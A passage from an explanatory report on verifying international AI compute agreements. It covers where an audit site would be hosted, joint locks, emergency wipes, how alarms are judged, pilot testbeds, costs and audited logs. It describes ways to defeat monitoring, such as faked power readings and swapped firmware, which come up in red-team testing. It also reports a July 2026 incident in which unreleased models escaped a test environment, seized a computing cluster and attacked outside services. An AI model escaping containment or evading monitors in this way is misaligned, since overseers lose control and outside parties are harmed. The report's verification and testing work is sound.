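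The wipe would have to leave too little memory for the developer to store the expected result in advance. One gibibyte of leftover memory could not hold the 810-gigabyte checkpoint from that example. But if 100 terabytes stayed unwiped, the developer could hide more than 100 such checkpoints, and a matching result would prove very little.

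## Who controls the site, and what it would take to build one

Even a neutral site with joint guards has to be in some country, and that country's government can seize it by force regardless of the treaty. Before construction starts, the parties therefore have to agree on the location, the locks, and what happens to the machines if the treaty collapses.

### Choosing a host country

Harack and colleagues compare the site to an embassy. An embassy's own state usually guards it, but the host country controls the streets outside and could storm the building. A cluster's host could also limit which people and equipment reach the site, and monitor any signals that leave it. Harack and colleagues advise planning for a seizure even if it seems unlikely.

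If the developer's state hosts the site, the weights never leave the country, but the verifier's tests are at greater risk. That could be acceptable when a secret military model has to pass fairly generic tests. If the verifier's state hosts the site, the tests are safer but the weights are at greater risk. A developer would be unlikely to send its best model there, though it might send an older one that has lost most of its value.

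Harack and colleagues think a neutral state might be one of the best overall options for hosting the site when both sides have a lot to lose. They expect hosting to give that state little diplomatic or military power. It could still threaten to close the site, so they suggest having several sites in different countries. A second site could also repeat a disputed audit. But each copy of a secret needs its own protection. If each site had a 2 percent chance of leaking a model, sending the model to three sites would raise the chance of a leak to almost 6 percent.

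| Host | Whose secrets are safer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's state | The developer's | The host could seize the tests or tamper with the audit |
| Verifier's state | The verifier's | The host could seize the weights |
| Neutral state | Neither side has an advantage | The host may be easy to pressure or attack |
| Several states | Depends on which site the parties use | More guards, and more copies to protect |

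A small neutral state might struggle to defend the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

American export rules also limit the choice. Under a November 2026 rule described in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a license to send chips to a foreign data center where Chinese firms can use the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. An audit cluster of 64 chips would probably stay below that limit, but a neutral site where a Chinese company trained on 10,000 chips would far exceed it. The US government could grant a license for a treaty it had signed, but it could also refuse later licenses and cut off spare parts.

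Two AI powers could instead each host a site. A state that seized the site on its own territory would then have to expect the other to do the same. The Cold War missile inspections are a precedent for this reciprocal arrangement. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that each side kept inspectors outside the other's factory for two decades.

Such an exchange works best between states with similar stakes. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, scored arms control treaties by how intensive their verification was. It attributes the highest scores, including those of the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, to political symmetry more than to the danger of the weapons. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand thorough checks from each other. But symmetry doesn't fully explain the scores, because the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also scored near the top even though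 its inspections applied only to Iran.

### Two locks on every door

Under joint physical control, each party can stop anything from entering or leaving. Each could fit its own lock to every outer door and run its own cameras, while guards from both parties patrol the corridors together. If a cooling pump failed, both parties would examine the replacement in an outer room, unlock the inner door together, and watch the technician install it. The old pump would stay inside until both had checked it for hidden data storage.

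The same rule gives each side a veto. At a site with 10,000 chips, if 5 percent fail each year, blocking replacements would take only about 40 chips a month out of service. But blocking a replacement cooling pump might force the whole hall to shut down within an hour. The parties therefore need to approve routine repairs in advance and keep critical spares inside. They also need a rule for fires, because a fire is a good pretext for bringing in people and equipment. The simplest rule would be to lock all data and cut the power before firefighters enter.

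Digital keys raise a similar problem. Cryptography can split a key among several parties so that an agreed number of them must cooperate to use it. Harack and colleagues discuss key splitting for licenses that allow chips to run, and the parties could also use it for backup copies of a model. If the developer, the verifier and a neutral institution each hold a share and all three shares are required, any one of them can block access, and losing one share makes the backup useless. If any two shares are enough, no one holder can block access, but the neutral institution could side with one party against the other.

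### What happens when someone leaves

In an orderly exit, the parties would have time to wipe the machines, check the wipes and return the hardware to its owners. The INF Treaty, for example, required six months' notice before withdrawal. A seizure might leave only minutes. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each party might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device with memory, without asking the other.

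Suppose a company is on day 80 of a 90-day training run at the site with 10,000 chips when the host's troops reach the fence.

1. Either party triggers the alarm. The machines delete the keys to their encrypted disks, which takes less than a second because the keys are so short. The troops could still take the disks but not read them.
2. The guards cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count this as a dependable last resort, since one switch can turn off every chip in a building. The machines' working memory usually fades within seconds or minutes, though an attacker who cools it quickly can preserve it for longer.
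3. If either party suspects that a rigged chip has kept a copy of a key, it destroys the machines as well. Destruction also denies the host $300 million worth of chips.

The locks and guards only have to delay the troops long enough for these steps. Amodo Design estimates that a wipe both sides can check takes at least 43 minutes, so it would probably be too slow.

The secrets are then fairly safe, but the company has lost 800,000 chip-days of work. It could have kept an encrypted backup elsewhere, though the verifier could block access if opening it required the verifier's key. If the company and a neutral institution can open the backup together, the work survives, but the company could then leave the agreement with its model. That weakens the leverage that pledged computing power is supposed to give the verifier. The parties have to choose between these outcomes in advance.

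A right to destroy the machines is also easy to abuse. The verifier could invent a threat on day 89 to set back a competitor. The developer could erase evidence the night before an audit. Hackers might trigger the system, or it could go off by accident. If each of the two parties' triggers had a 1 percent chance of misfiring in a year, the chance of losing the site within ten years would be about 18 percent.

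Separating the right to delete data from the right to destroy machines would prevent some of this. Each party could delete the keys to its own data at any time, but destroying the machines would require both parties' consent or clear signs of a break-in. A developer that deleted its keys before an audit would have to supply the same data again, with matching hashes, or fail the audit. The parties could also deposit enough money with a third party to replace the chips, though this would not restore any lead a party had lost.

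These risks are much easier to accept at a small audit site. It has few chips and holds only copies, so destroying it would mainly delay the next audit. An unrestricted right to destroy a training site would let a rival wipe out years of work.

### When a mismatch may be only a fault

Most alarms at a working site will probably have innocent causes, such as a broken chip or a wrongly recorded software version. Harack and colleagues suggest that if the parties and a neutral institution each install their own hashing device, the three devices could automatically alert everyone when their commitments differ. If two agree and the third does not, investigators know which device to examine first, but they still have to find out why it differed.

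The meaning of an alarm depends on how suspicious the verifier already was. By Bayes' rule,

odds of cheating after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if the developer cheats ÷ chance of an alarm if it is honest).

Suppose a cheating developer has a 95 percent chance of causing a lasting mismatch in a given year, and an honest one has a 10 percent chance. A lasting mismatch then multiplies the odds that the developer is cheating by 9.5. An official who had put the chance of cheating at 1 percent would raise it to about 9 percent, and one who had put it at 30 percent would raise it to about 80 percent. Both would be reasoning correctly, but only the second would be likely to call for sanctions.

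The parties therefore need an agreed procedure that reveals a little more at each step and has to end in a finding. It could look like this:

1. Everyone receives the alert at the same time, and nobody may wipe the data involved.
2. A different machine repeats the replay. If there were 17 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, and a repeat cleared 999 out of 1,000 of them, about six a year would remain.
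3. The developer loads more technical records into the sealed cluster, such as batch sizes and error logs. Only a new verdict leaves.
4. The cluster opens more records from the same machine and the same hours. A broken chip should cause errors in unrelated jobs too.
5. Inspectors compare the machine with the register and, if necessary, send parts to a laboratory.
6. A human assessor examines whatever is still in dispute, under the restrictions that Harack and colleagues propose for such work.
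7. By a fixed deadline, a joint panel declares a fault, a violation or an unresolved case.

Unresolved cases need their own consequences. Without any, a developer could blame every violation on a broken chip. But if every unresolved case counted as a violation, honest developers would eventually be punished for ordinary hardware failures. The parties could set a yearly allowance based on the normal failure rate, and the verifier could sample more often from any developer who exceeds it. The parties should also limit how often the verifier can demand the later steps, because each one could reveal the developer's secrets.

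### Daley's objection

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismological findings. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left underground tests out. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes this episode as a warning for AI.

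Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that in AI verification, solving one problem can make another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more, so the fear of espionage grows. Better analysis speeds up the cycle, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to infer secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of chip reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better tools.

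Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system separates the fact of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A sealed audit cluster that releases only a verdict comes close, since better analysis inside the cluster reveals nothing more outside it. But the verifier also sees chip registers, repair visits and the timing of commitments, which are the kind of records that worry Daley. Sending reports on a fixed schedule would hide some of the timing. Daley considers it unproven that filterability can work against a state.

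The cluster does less to settle how much checking is enough. Sampling formulas can express this in numbers, such as a 95 percent chance of catching 3,000 false records, but opponents can still dispute the assumptions behind them. In the test-ban debate, opponents of a ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. That was true, but its usefulness for cheating depended on geology and engineering that nobody knew well. Critics of a cluster could similarly treat every possible chip implant as proof that verification is hopeless.

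Daley proposes ways to slow the cycle, which he doesn't think anyone can fully break. Experts from both sides would test monitoring systems together before governments harden their positions. They would also test claims about evasion under conditions agreed in advance and publish what remains uncertain. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) add that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. Avoiding worst-case thinking is sensible where cheating would bring a modest gain, but it is harder if a government believes that one hidden training run could decide the competition. Daley concedes that a state with a decisive lead may have no reason to accept monitoring at all.

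Joint testing could begin without a treaty. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system later used for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these steps include no verification, but they would give the two governments a place to discuss a joint test.

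### From demonstrations to a full site

Engineers have begun to build parts of a cluster, but a complete one is still a proposal. A workshop started by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought about 40 people to Berkeley for two days. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on a minimum design. The developer declares its work, devices added to existing data centers record the traffic, and a separate cluster with tightly limited outgoing data checks the declarations. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Participants thought small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could still be nearly representative of a treaty system.

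The hardware company Amodo Design is working on such a demonstration. The company's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' replay method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a smaller system with a more demanding test. Lucid, a startup, is fitting monitoring devices to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute that uses its machines for real work. The system has to show where the chips are, how they are being used and which model they have loaded. The institute's team then attacks it, for example by replacing firmware, faking power readings or opening the hardware. Lucid doesn't see the attack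 plan in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish the failures.

This independence makes Lucid's project especially valuable, because most designs for mutually verified clusters have never been tested by a determined attacker. The project's targets are modest, however. One is to estimate computing work from power use to within 10 percent, but an error that large could hide the work of 10,000 chips in a hall of 100,000. Lucid says that the result will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

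In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a path to a full site. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead a consortium with AI companies and private donors. The consortium would first provide shared test hardware and offer prizes for solving well-defined problems. In a larger contest, each team would run a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others, and win money for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Finally, the consortium would coordinate a fully verifiable data center and have intelligence agencies look for ways to evade its checks.

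| Project | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design from the Berkeley workshop | Small demonstrations | Agreed in outline; short of people and money |
| Amodo Design's pilot | One rack of H200s | Begun |
| Lucid Computing's testbed | 16 H100s | Begun; planned to take 18 months |
| IFP's shared test hardware | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars | Proposed |
| IFP's cheating contest | Clusters under 1 megawatt, or roughly 1,000 H100s | Proposed |
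| IFP's verifiable data center | A series of pilots leading to a complete site | Proposed |

Lucid's host has public funding, but neither Lucid's nor Amodo's announcement gives a budget. IFP hopes that companies will donate hardware and that philanthropists will pay for the prizes.

### Cost, time and the security gap

A major power could afford the hardware for an audit site under either approach to untrusted chips. IFP prices an advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at more than $3 million, though it gives no total for a verifiable data center. At IFP's price, three duplicate racks, one for each party and one for a neutral institution, would cost a little over $9 million. The shared cluster of 64 chips described earlier would need about $38 million worth of chips, including those that inspectors destroy.

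Guards could soon cost more than the racks. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so two sides with ten posts each would need 100 guards. If each guard cost $150,000 a year, the annual total would be $15 million. Designing and testing the special devices would add to this, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of that cost.

Money is probably less of an obstacle than time. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, and they assumed five years in their summary table. They thought construction of a neutral site could start immediately. But a year later, IFP counted barely 50 people working on technical AI verification worldwide, too few for the effort Harack and colleagues assumed. If serious work began in 2027 and took five years, it would finish in about 2032.

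Security could take longer still. Harack and colleagues say the main technical barriers to a neutral site are security problems that have no publicly known robust solution and become harder when a rival can inspect the site. RAND, a research organization, defines Security Level 5 as protection against the top-priority attacks of the most capable states. Participants at the Berkeley workshop found that its requirements for encrypted network traffic might conflict with the proposed monitoring, probably because the taps have to match their hashes to readable data. The participants discussed workarounds, but moving secrets safely into the audit cluster remained a key challenge.

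Current data centers fall far short of that level. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A leading state could also bribe staff, intercept deliveries and spend years preparing. Lucid cites an Amodo progress report that rates physical security, tap installation and replay server security as not on track.

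An early site would therefore be safest if it held only secrets that both sides could tolerate losing. The parties could start with older models and tests they plan to retire, and add more valuable ones only after repeated attempts to break in had failed.

### Audited logs and the domestic case

A government that only wants to check its own companies has cheaper options. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose audited records of how AI companies use their chips. A company would log every job with its chip-hours, its owner and, depending on the type of job, the code or model involved. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check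 the results. In one example, a company cuts its research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power and uses 51 percent to serve customers.

Audited logs need no new chips or sealed buildings, and companies could begin producing them soon. However, each company writes its own logs. Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because one would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with 100,000 chips could misreport the work of 6,000. At 10^15 operations per second each, those chips would pass 10^24 operations, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about two days.

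That error may be tolerable within one country, where a regulator can question staff, protect whistleblowers and take executives to court. For this reason, IFP thinks domestic enforcement may need no new technology. Between rival states, a 6 percent error could hide a major project, and no company would let a rival state's auditor read its code and job records. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with domestic limits on how companies use their computing power and moving to international ones if possible. Records designed for a domestic auditor could later serve as the declarations that a shared cluster checks.

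A domestic regulator might want a shared cluster when an audit involves secrets that the law protects poorly. It may need to run classified weapons tests on an unreleased model, or search private conversations for signs of misuse without reading the rest. Harack and colleagues suggest that a regulator could build its own "neutral" facility and let industry and civil society groups verify that the regulator had no way to expose business secrets or personal data. This might reduce opposition to the audits.

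A facility for a company and its regulator would be much easier to build than one for rival states, because both sides could trust the chip maker and ordinary guards. If the regulator only needs to know how many chips the company devotes to research, audited logs would be enough.
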